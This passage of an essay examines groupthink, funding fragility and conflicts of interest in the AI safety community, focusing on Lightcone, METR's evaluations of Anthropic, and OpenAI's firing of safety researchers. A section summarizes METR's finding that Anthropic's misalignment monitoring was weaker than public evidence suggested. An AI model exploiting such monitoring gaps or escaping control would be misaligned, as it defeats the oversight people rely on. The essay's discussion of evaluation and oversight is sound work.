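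These changes are real but mostly affect selection. Someone who finds BlueDot through LinkedIn may have no ties to effective altruism, but she then takes the same course as thousands of others and probably reads many of the same authors. Recruiting from outside lowers *r* only if newcomers keep some of their own ways of thinking.

One reader asked how the community would compare with academia and expected academia to do no better. The comparison matters, but none of the studies here makes it. Academics also cite their friends, follow fashions and defer to famous professors. If *r* were 0.3 in both AI safety and economics, the problem in AI safety would not be unusual.

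Others defended insularity because people who trust each other can work faster, sharing half-finished results and starting projects without months of vetting. One reader argued that a closed culture is necessary for excellence, contrasting Newton, Einstein and von Neumann with the slow committees of academia. These are odd examples, since all three held university posts. Speed is a good defence if the community also corrects its mistakes quickly, but interpretability researchers took about two years to run the kind of test that Stephen Casper had asked for. Another reader, who runs an AI safety programme, agreed with Ford that the community has a start-up mentality and spends too little time checking its assumptions.

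Open disagreement is probably the strongest reply to the charge of groupthink. Casper publicly criticized interpretability, David Krueger publicly criticized LessWrong, and Raymond Arnold publicly criticized the 80,000 Hours job board. Even Ford's article appeared in a publication whose main funder also pays for much of the field she was criticizing.

But most of this dissent concerns methods, strategy and institutions. Someone who thinks existential risk from AI is a fantasy can also post on LessWrong, but moderators will expect a newcomer to answer the existing arguments first, and few organizations in the field would hire that person. This is partly reasonable, since a charity needn't employ people who think the problem it works on doesn't exist. As a result, though, the community hears its most basic beliefs criticized mainly by outsiders, whom it has less reason to take seriously.

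Members also cite things they noticed early. In early 2020 some LessWrong users took the new coronavirus seriously while most of the public didn't, and one reportedly made a large profit by betting on it. Forum users disagree about how impressive this was. Some virologists and preppers were at least as quick, and newspapers had already reported the outbreak. The risk from AI is a better example, since most academics used to dismiss the subject and governments now run institutes for it. An insular group may find it easier to hold on to an unpopular idea, whether right or wrong.

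### A partial test

We can begun to check the community's beliefs about the pace of AI progress against what happened. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with actual results. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Company leaders mostly overestimated it, but only slightly, and someone who expected their six-month predictions to take six to 18 months would have done well.

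Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, also scored his own predictions. In March 2025 he had argued that there was a significant chance of artificial general intelligence by 2030, and many people accused him of repeating the companies' hype. He had correctly expected the main causes of progress to keep working, but his numbers were too low. For instance, he predicted that models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics, by the end of 2026, but they reached 94% by September.

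If worried people were talking each other into exaggerated beliefs about AI, we would expect them to overestimate how fast it improves. Todd was more bullish than most but still underestimated it, which counts against this version of the groupthink charge. The superforecasters, who mostly aren't part of this community, underestimated it by even more, and because they missed in the same direction as one another, they show that outsiders' errors can be highly correlated too.

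The test is only partial because Todd didn't score the AI safety community as a group, and one prominent member can't represent it. Also, if a hundred people got a correct forecast from the same source, it should count as roughly one success rather than a hundred. Company leaders did fairly well even though they had a financial reason to be optimistic, so a biased group can still be right when events happen to match its bias.

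Fast progress also doesn't test the community's more alarming beliefs. Someone could have predicted every benchmark score correctly and still be wrong about whether advanced AI will escape human control. That question depends on different arguments, and a good record of predicting how fast AI would progress is only a modest reason to trust them.

### Remedies

The most elaborate proposal is a code of research norms from July 2026. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, sets out eight principles. In simplified form, researchers would have to:

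- publish their plans in advance and release their code and data
- report failures, funding and conflicts of interest
- claim no more than their evidence supports
- have an independent team try to break any major safety result
- keep datasets and models available for others to check
- publish critics' reports alongside the paper
- keep an up-to-date register of what they don't know
- separate fact from speculation

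A reviewer gives a paper 0, 1 or 2 for each principle. Researchers with a good reason to withhold something can do so if they list what they are withholding and explain why. Keivan Navaie of Lancaster University would add random audits and choose some papers by lottery for independent checks, to stop people from treating the code as a box-ticking exercise.

In a pilot, Navaie read ten alignment papers to see which of these practices they already followed. Nine discussed their limitations or remaining risks, four reported worst-case or adversarial tests, and only one met the standard for transparency. None cited an independent check of its main claim. Navaie considers this the strongest result and gives a 95% confidence interval of 0% to 27.8%. But a paper can hardly cite a replication done after it was published, so a low figure was almost inevitable. Navaie also coded all ten papers alone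 and had no mainstream AI papers for comparison. A larger study with a second reader is under way.

There is some evidence that people can apply the scoring system consistently. Navaie's team tried it on eight influential papers, and a second person scored three of them. The two readers agreed on 83% of the 24 scores for those three papers. This does not show that papers with high scores are more often right.

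The principle most relevant to groupthink is independent checking, which works only if the checkers make different mistakes from the original team. A replication by two former colleagues from the same fellowship might add very little. Choosing checkers by lottery would help if the pool included people from outside the community. But the code applies to claims in papers, so it wouldn't affect who gets hired or which subjects people study.

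Some remedies are much easier to adopt. Summerfield and colleagues recommend that anyone who reports a striking example of bad behaviour also say how often it happened and under what conditions. They note that some researchers already use control conditions and register parts of their analysis in advance. These practices would have exposed many of the problems with ape language research years earlier, and they don't require anyone to leave the community or change their mind about AI.

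Bringing in outsiders takes more effort. Roytburg and Miller propose joint conferences with mixed panels of reviewers, and shared tests that require a model both to resist misuse and to treat different groups fairly. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh suggest workshops where the two sides argue directly about their disagreements, since putting them in separate sessions at the same event achieves little. The Alignment Journal's plan to pay reviewers from neighbouring fields could also help. These ideas are sensible but untested, and outsiders will make different errors from insiders only if organizers choose them for their expertise, not because they already sympathize with the community.

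The cascade example suggests the simpler step of collecting people's judgements before they hear anyone else's. Grantmakers could score an application before discussing it, and a forum could hide a new post's karma for its first day. Collecting judgements this way would also let researchers measure *r*. If a few hundred people in AI safety privately answered fifty questions that would be settled within a year, researchers could calculate how strongly their errors were correlated and compare that with the correlation among machine learning professors or superforecasters who answered the same questions.

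## What are the dangers of close ties and of relying on a few organizations?

In December 2025 Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit that runs LessWrong, the Alignment Forum and Lighthaven, had less than a month's money in the bank. It told readers that it needed about $2 million to get through 2026, and that if it raised less than $1.4 million it would probably shut down and start selling Lighthaven. Habryka promised that LessWrong's existing posts would end up somewhere suitable, but didn't expect to keep running the site on a much smaller budget.

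### How LessWrong nearly ran out of money

Lighthaven cost about $3.6 million in 2025, including $1 million of mortgage interest, and earned about $3.2 million, mostly from renting out space. LessWrong and Lightcone's other projects cost another $1.7 million. Lightcone also had to pay $1 million of interest deferred from 2024, so donors had to cover $3.1 million.

The field has several large funders, but Lightcone listed a problem with almost every one:

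| Possible funder | Problem |
|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Good Ventures, the foundation that supplies most of its money, had stopped funding this kind of work |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) | About half its evaluators usually have to stand aside because they are friends with Lightcone's staff, and Lightcone gets only half of what the rest recommend until the withheld half adds up to $1.29 million, in return for a $1.7 million advance |
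| EA Infrastructure Fund | It gave a grant in 2025, but Lightcone expected its new leaders to worry more about reputation |
| FTX Future Fund | It no longer exists, and Lightcone needed the advance from SFF's donor to settle with FTX's estate |
| Government and company programmes | They pay for research, not for forums or buildings |

Lightcone says its former institutional funders still consider it highly cost-effective, but that politics or their own rules keep them from funding it. Eli Rose, who worked on Open Philanthropy's grants to Lightcone, partly supports this. Rose thinks LessWrong and the Alignment Forum have been strongly positive for AI safety. But Rose also wrote that Open Philanthropy hadn't decided whether to continue the grants when Good Ventures withdrew, and Rose was unsure what it would have decided. Rose guessed that the benefit of extra money falls faster at LessWrong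 than at many other grantees, because users write most of the site's content.

Lightcone might not have kept its grants on merit, but its grantmakers never finished assessing it because one foundation had changed its mind about a whole area.

Lightcone Infrastructure raised enough from donors to stay open. By June 2026 its donation page, *Our 2026 Fundraiser*, showed $1,457,155 of the $2 million goal, only about $57,000 more than the minimum it needed. Donors could also give in other ways, so the full total was probably higher.

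Late in 2026 Lightcone was still running LessWrong and Lighthaven, and had completed the first grant round on Lightcone Commons, its new platform for donors. Donors pay a fee of 5% of each grant, with 3% going to Lightcone and 2% to the evaluators. To raise $2 million a year from its share, Lightcone would have to handle about $67 million of grants a year, nearly twice what SFF recommended in 2025. Anthropic's staff have enough money to give away to make this possible. But LessWrong's budget would then depend partly on the share prices of AI companies, and Lightcone describes itself as relatively adversarial towards those companies.

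Lightcone had previously refused to apply for money from Lightspeed Grants, a funding round it ran, because it worried about corruption and bad incentives. A flat fee is less of a problem, since Lightcone earns the same whichever project gets the grant.

Lightcone's near-closure matters because the organization does so many jobs. It helped build the software that SFF and others have used to give away over $100 million. It designed the website for *AI 2027*, a scenario about the arrival of superhuman AI that people viewed more than 9 million times in 2025. It also took over the AI Risk Mitigation Fund that year, and Habryka helps manage the Long-Term Future Fund. If Lightcone had closed, the field would have had to find others to run its main forum, a large venue and part of its grantmaking system all at once.

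Lightcone relies heavily on a few organizations too. MATS booked Lighthaven for five months of 2025 and paid about $1.2 million, more than a third of the venue's revenue. MATS then decided to move to its own space.

### What Lightcone's critics say

Lightcone's appeal reprinted a lot of criticism. One commenter on the previous year's appeal calculated that six staff cost $1.4 million, or about $230,000 each, and asked whether Lightcone had considered halving salaries. Lightcone says it pays about 70% of what its staff could earn in industry, and that the percentage has been falling. Advertising is its other obvious source of money, but Lightcone estimated that ads would bring in about $40,000 a year for a site that costs over $1 million.

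Some people who value LessWrong doubt that spending more on it would make it better. One worried that new features were making the site busier and more distracting, but became more optimistic after Habryka replied with details. Another thinks LessWrong's weighted voting encourages groupthink, and wanted Lightcone to split into two or three organizations so that donors could support Lighthaven without also paying for LessWrong.

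A split would also make a crisis at one project less likely to threaten the others. The drawback is that projects can benefit from shared management, as Lightcone says the Inkhaven writing residency did from having the website and the building run together. The extra safety seems worth some inconvenience for a field that relies this much on one nonprofit.

Other critics object to how Lightcone uses its venue, Lighthaven, which hosted an event where Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, spoke. Mikhail Samin, who recommends against donating, says that some donors regretted their gifts after learning more about the organization's policies. Samin also accuses Habryka of putting personal conflicts above shared goals, but the public account omits too many details for an outsider to judge it well. Lightcone describes its infrastructure as "opinionatedly neutral" and says it is meant to help people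 who strongly disagree. That policy is reasonable for a conference centre. But Lightcone also asks for donations on the grounds that the venue helps humanity's future go well, and some donors evidently expected it to be choosier about its guests.

Lightcone's defenders can point to a 2023 Open Philanthropy survey of about 350 people. Respondents named LessWrong or Lightcone's other work 55 times among their most important influences, and 80,000 Hours 125 times. Lightcone divided these numbers by each organization's spending and got 6.8 mentions per $1 million for itself and 6.4 for 80,000 Hours. It calls this calculation "an abuse of numbers", and the difference is far too small to show which is better value. Rose adds that the survey reached people who had already benefited, so it would mostly miss anyone LessWrong had harmed or put off.

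### Who evaluates the companies?

A conflict of interest is a relationship or financial stake that could bias someone's judgement, even if it doesn't. Conflicts matter particularly at METR, the evaluation group, because governments and the public increasingly rely on it to judge how dangerous AI models are.

METR has documented links to both the companies and the donors:

- According to Transformer, METR's founder and several of its researchers came from frontier AI companies. It has also hired people from Coefficient Giving, 80,000 Hours and Longview Philanthropy, which advises donors.
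- METR began as a project of the Alignment Research Center. The center's founder, Paul Christiano, had worked at OpenAI. By late 2025 Christiano was head of safety at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and was married to a senior AI adviser at Coefficient Giving.
- In 2024 Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, was an unpaid adviser to METR. METR's *Holden Karnofsky* page disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president.
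- METR works at Constellation, the shared office in Berkeley, which also hosts some AI company staff. METR has acknowledged that some of its own staff have "strong social ties" to company employees.
- OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have given METR access to models and free usage.

Transformer suggests that almost every AI safety researcher in the Bay Area has close friends, colleagues or lovers in the same office or at an AI company. Its sources thought people generally handled these relationships in good faith. It also points out that academics marry each other so often that they have a name, the "two-body problem", for the trouble couples have finding jobs at the same university.

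To guard against conflicts of interest, METR gets its funding from donations and promises to disclose any conflicts it can't remove. In *elizabethbarnes's quick takes*, its founder, Beth Barnes, wrote that METR had never accepted payment from frontier companies for running evaluations. She also explained that METR can't simply avoid people with industry connections, because the companies' safety arguments increasingly depend on details of how they train their models. METR therefore needs staff who could otherwise work at those companies, and it has to compete with them on pay.

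Gyges thinks these precautions are far from enough in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had proposed that every frontier company give outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have. He compared this with banking, where government supervisors sometimes work inside the banks. Gyges replies that METR isn't really independent, doesn't have enough staff, and could lose any authority it has if Anthropic chose to take it away. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to withdraw from evaluating Anthropic if it had to follow the rules for accountants, who generally can't audit people they have lived with or dated.

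The comparison with accountants is fair, but thousands of accountants have never met anyone at the company they audit. Very few people can assess a frontier company's safety case, and many of them have worked at such a company or know someone who does. Even some people who don't consider METR independent can't think of a better candidate. Gyges's point about authority is harder to answer, because METR would have no authority even if nobody there knew anyone at Anthropic.

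### What METR wrote about Anthropic

METR's October 2026 review of Anthropic's risk report was harsher than we would expect if these ties made METR go easy on the company. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do such harm, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

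Anthropic had the right to veto METR's review or remove any part of it. It removed nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions while Anthropic checked the review. The reviewers had seen only the internal version of the report, so their assessment was fairly light.

METR then got much better access. Kanehiro Akinai (2026) reported in the Japanese online newspaper Nihon Jiji Shimbun that on 15 October Anthropic began giving six METR staff nearly the same access to its internal tools as its own risk team has, along with company hardware and desks. Anthropic can't veto the METR staff's risk analysis.

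Two further assessments came out on 5 November. METR again agreed, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), that catastrophic risk had been low, but thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI that automates AI research. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems twice as quickly as the year before, even though Amodei was calling for a slowdown. The headline was unwelcome publicity for Anthropic two weeks before it sold shares to the public.

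These reviews are good evidence that METR's staff can criticize people they know, but weaker evidence that the ties have no effect. Both times, METR agreed with Anthropic on the most important question, whether the risk was low. An evaluator who wanted to stay on good terms with a company might criticize its methods harshly and still accept its conclusion. METR's conclusion may well be correct, but we can't judge that from the tone of its reviews.

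Redactions make this harder to check. Anthropic can't block METR's analysis, but it can remove confidential information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that the evaluators could freely share their main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic removed most of the evidence they had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to protect information that could speed up other AI developers, which is a good reason for secrecy. METR published a table of what it could and couldn't discuss, but it also says that much of the hidden evidence has several plausible interpretations. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement on the points where a friendship might affect it.

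Anthropic could show the private evidence it gives METR to a second team of evaluators who have no friends or former colleagues at the company. If they reached similar conclusions, METR's ties would matter much less. The second team would be slower and would probably misunderstand some things, but the comparison would still be worth doing.

### When the overseers' donors own the shares

Company money can also reach evaluators through employees' donations. *EA as a Moloch nobody chose*, an EA Forum post, asks what happens when an AI company's staff become the main funders of the organizations that are supposed to oversee it. METR's rule against payment for evaluations doesn't remove this concern, because an Anthropic employee can donate as a private person.

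The sums are large partly because Anthropic matches its employees' gifts. According to a comment on Carlsmith's announcement of his move, Anthropic matches gifts from fairly early employees three to one on up to half their shares, and gifts from later employees one to one on up to a quarter. An early employee with $10 million in shares could therefore give $5 million and, with the $15 million match, direct $20 million in total to charity.

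Most of these donors probably want honest evaluations, since many joined Anthropic because they were worried about AI. But a report that leads a government to restrict Anthropic's models could also reduce the value of what its employees have left to give. This can affect evaluators even if nobody threatens them, because they know where next year's budget is coming from.

Strict rules about conflicts of interest have drawbacks in a small field. SFF makes evaluators stand aside when they are friends with an applicant, which protects it from favouritism. But about half the evaluators typically know Lightcone's staff that well, and Lightcone says the rule substantially reduces its funding. The rule also excludes some of the people best able to judge Lightcone's work.

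A conflict-of-interest rule that suits a large profession may leave a small one with nobody qualified to judge. The sensible compromise is probably to be strictest where the public relies on the result, as with safety evaluations, and to accept disclosure of close ties in more routine cases. The field could also recruit more people from outside its social circle, which would make strict rules easier to follow.

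### The dismissals at OpenAI

On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, 2026) gives both sides' accounts. OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation found that the three had broken its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

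The three researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its interests before safety. Korbak says that the stated problem was the manner of communication with METR, and that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three also said they feared that communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

Outsiders can't settle the dispute without seeing the messages and the policies. The two accounts may also be compatible. An employee can break a confidentiality rule by telling an evaluator something it needs to know, and that rule can hide safety problems even if the company has honest commercial reasons for it.

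Whatever OpenAI's reasons were, the dismissals probably made its other employees more careful about what they tell METR. Evaluators rely on employees to tell them which questions to ask, and firing an employee is much easier than proving that the firing was unfair.

There were already signs that OpenAI's staff had to be careful about what they published. A former employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff searched papers and blog posts for anything unflattering, and that researchers avoided projects they didn't expect to be able to publish. A former OpenAI researcher also said that the bar was much lower for claims about how good AI would be than for claims about its downsides.

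If the arrangement at Anthropic lets METR's staff look things up themselves, no Anthropic employee has to risk their job by telling them. But Anthropic still decides how long the access lasts.

### Does AI safety speed up AI?

Scott Alexander made the best-known version of this complaint in a 2022 essay on Astral Codex Ten. He asked readers to imagine a friendly "fossil fuel community" in which oil companies and environmentalists went to the same parties, and Greta Thunberg might get bored of protesting and become a coal baron. He thought AI safety worked much like this, since two of the largest safety teams were at DeepMind and OpenAI, the two largest companies making AI more capable.

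The history Alexander describes is more worrying than the parties, because people concerned about AI safety helped to start all three of the leading companies. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, was an early advocate of AI safety. OpenAI's founders presented it as a way to make sure AI benefited humanity, though Alexander thinks it probably started a race with DeepMind. Safety researchers then left OpenAI to found Anthropic, which raised $580 million. He says most of the money came from rationalists and effective altruists who believed Anthropic would be safer.

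Lightcone Infrastructure's fundraising appeal supports part of this history. Lightcone claims that ideas from LessWrong have clearly and heavily influenced the leaders of at least four of the five biggest AI companies, which it lists as OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, DeepMind and xAI, though it offers this as evidence that important people read the site.

The strength of the evidence varies by company. Legg posted on LessWrong early on and has credited Yudkowsky for his decision to work on artificial general intelligence, and many of Anthropic's leaders read the site or write for it. The link to Elon Musk, who founded xAI, is less direct. Lightcone says that Musk has clearly read a lot of LessWrong, but its argument relies partly on the influence of *Superintelligence*, a book by Nick Bostrom that drew on LessWrong's ideas. One of the examples for OpenAI is that its co-founder Ilya Sutskever attended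 a rationality workshop in 2015, which doesn't show that the workshop changed what he did afterwards.

If the claim is right, it also supports Alexander's worry, because a forum that persuaded people that advanced AI would be enormously important may have persuaded some of them to build it. Lightcone says its estimates of its own impact assume that the ideas it spreads will improve the world, which it says is not obvious.

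Nobody knows how much later these companies would have appeared without the safety community. Google researchers introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017. Google and Facebook would have had good commercial reasons to develop it anyway. OpenAI may have brought the race forward by a few years, or by much less.

Founders and early investors probably matter far more than trainees. If five of every hundred people from a training programme end up making models more capable, they do so at companies with thousands of employees that could usually have hired someone else. A person who starts a company, or gives it its first $100 million, is much harder to replace. So the history is a stronger argument against funding new AI companies than against teaching students about alignment.

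### The case for staying friends

Alexander himself concluded that the community should keep its alliance with the companies. He thought their safety teams did good work and had access to the latest models because the companies liked AI safety. A campaign against the companies could end that. It could also make AI researchers resent AI safety the way Texas oilmen resent environmentalists, and the field needs to recruit some of those researchers.

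His main argument was that shaming works best on companies that care about criticism, so a campaign might slow down the most careful ones and let others overtake them. He asked whether people would prefer OpenAI to build superintelligence in 2040, Facebook in 2044 or China in 2048. He made up these dates and admitted that the answer could change if slowing the leaders delayed superintelligence by 30 years instead of four, because safety research might progress much further in that time.

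The argument works only if careful companies use their lead to be careful. Anthropic is the best test so far, because its chief executive, Dario Amodei, says publicly that he wants to slow down, yet the company's development has sped up. Amodei may still be sincere, since a company that slows down alone may just lose its lead, as Alexander's argument predicts. But putting concerned people in charge of a leading company hasn't been enough to slow the race.

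Concerned employees may still change what a company builds, even if they can't change its pace. They can find a dangerous flaw before release or design better monitoring. But critics of the 80,000 Hours job board point out that this work can also make the product more attractive.

When AI companies hire safety researchers, they also leave fewer for METR and universities to hire. If the companies employ most of the people who could check their work, outside oversight can weaken even as the companies' safety teams improve.

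### What coordination would need

Suppose two rival companies are each deciding whether to pause. We can measure every outcome against what happens if neither does. If both pause, each gains *G*, because the world is safer. A company that pauses alone loses *L*, and a company that continues while its rival pauses gains *T*. If a company thinks its rival will pause with probability *q*, it does better by pausing when

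*qG* − (1 − *q*)*L* > *qT*

With invented values of 2 for *G*, 4 for *L* and 1 for *T*, a company should pause only if it is more than 80% sure that its rival will too. If *T* is 3, the company gains more from cheating than from a joint pause, so it shouldn't pause even if it is certain that its rival will.

Shared information helps companies estimate *q*, because each can see whether the other has really stopped. This is why Amodei called embedded evaluators the key step in making it possible to verify promises to slow down. Friendships between the companies' employees may help a little, but the dismissals at OpenAI show how risky it is to depend on informal conversations. Evaluators working inside every company would be much more reliable, provided they could tell the other companies what they found. If each company can redact what matters most, its rivals won't learn much.

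The companies would also have to agree on red lines, meaning specific events or capabilities that would make them stop. A red line has to be clear enough that people can agree when somebody has crossed it. Anthropic had an early warning threshold for automated AI research, but METR concluded only that the models had "plausibly" crossed it. If a company and a well-informed evaluator can't be sure whether models have crossed a threshold the company wrote for itself, competitors would argue about it even more.

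Finally, someone has to be able to act on a warning. METR can publish one, but it can't make Anthropic stop training a model. Bank supervisors have legal authority, which is the biggest difference between Amodei's banking example and his proposal. A government that could fine companies or block a release would reduce *T*, the reward for cheating. In 2022 Alexander suggested that big companies might welcome such rules if they kept smaller competitors out. He disliked the idea but was willing to accept it. American rules wouldn't bind Chinese companies, though, so a lasting pause would also need an agreement with China. Alexander thought that sounded really hard, but he conceded the point when policy experts asked him whether it was harder than solving alignment.

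When he asked those experts what the plan was, some said they thought somebody else was working on it, and others said it might be a secret.

Until governments act, a company's employees have some power to enforce red lines because they can threaten to leave. Before joining Anthropic, at least one person wrote down what would make them quit, including a severe or wilful breach of the company's safety policy. They also decided not to count their pay or pledged donations as reasons to stay. A private list protects one person's judgement from the pressures of the job. Several hundred employees publishing the same list would put much more pressure on the company, since a single resignation mostly leaves it with one fewer person who objects.
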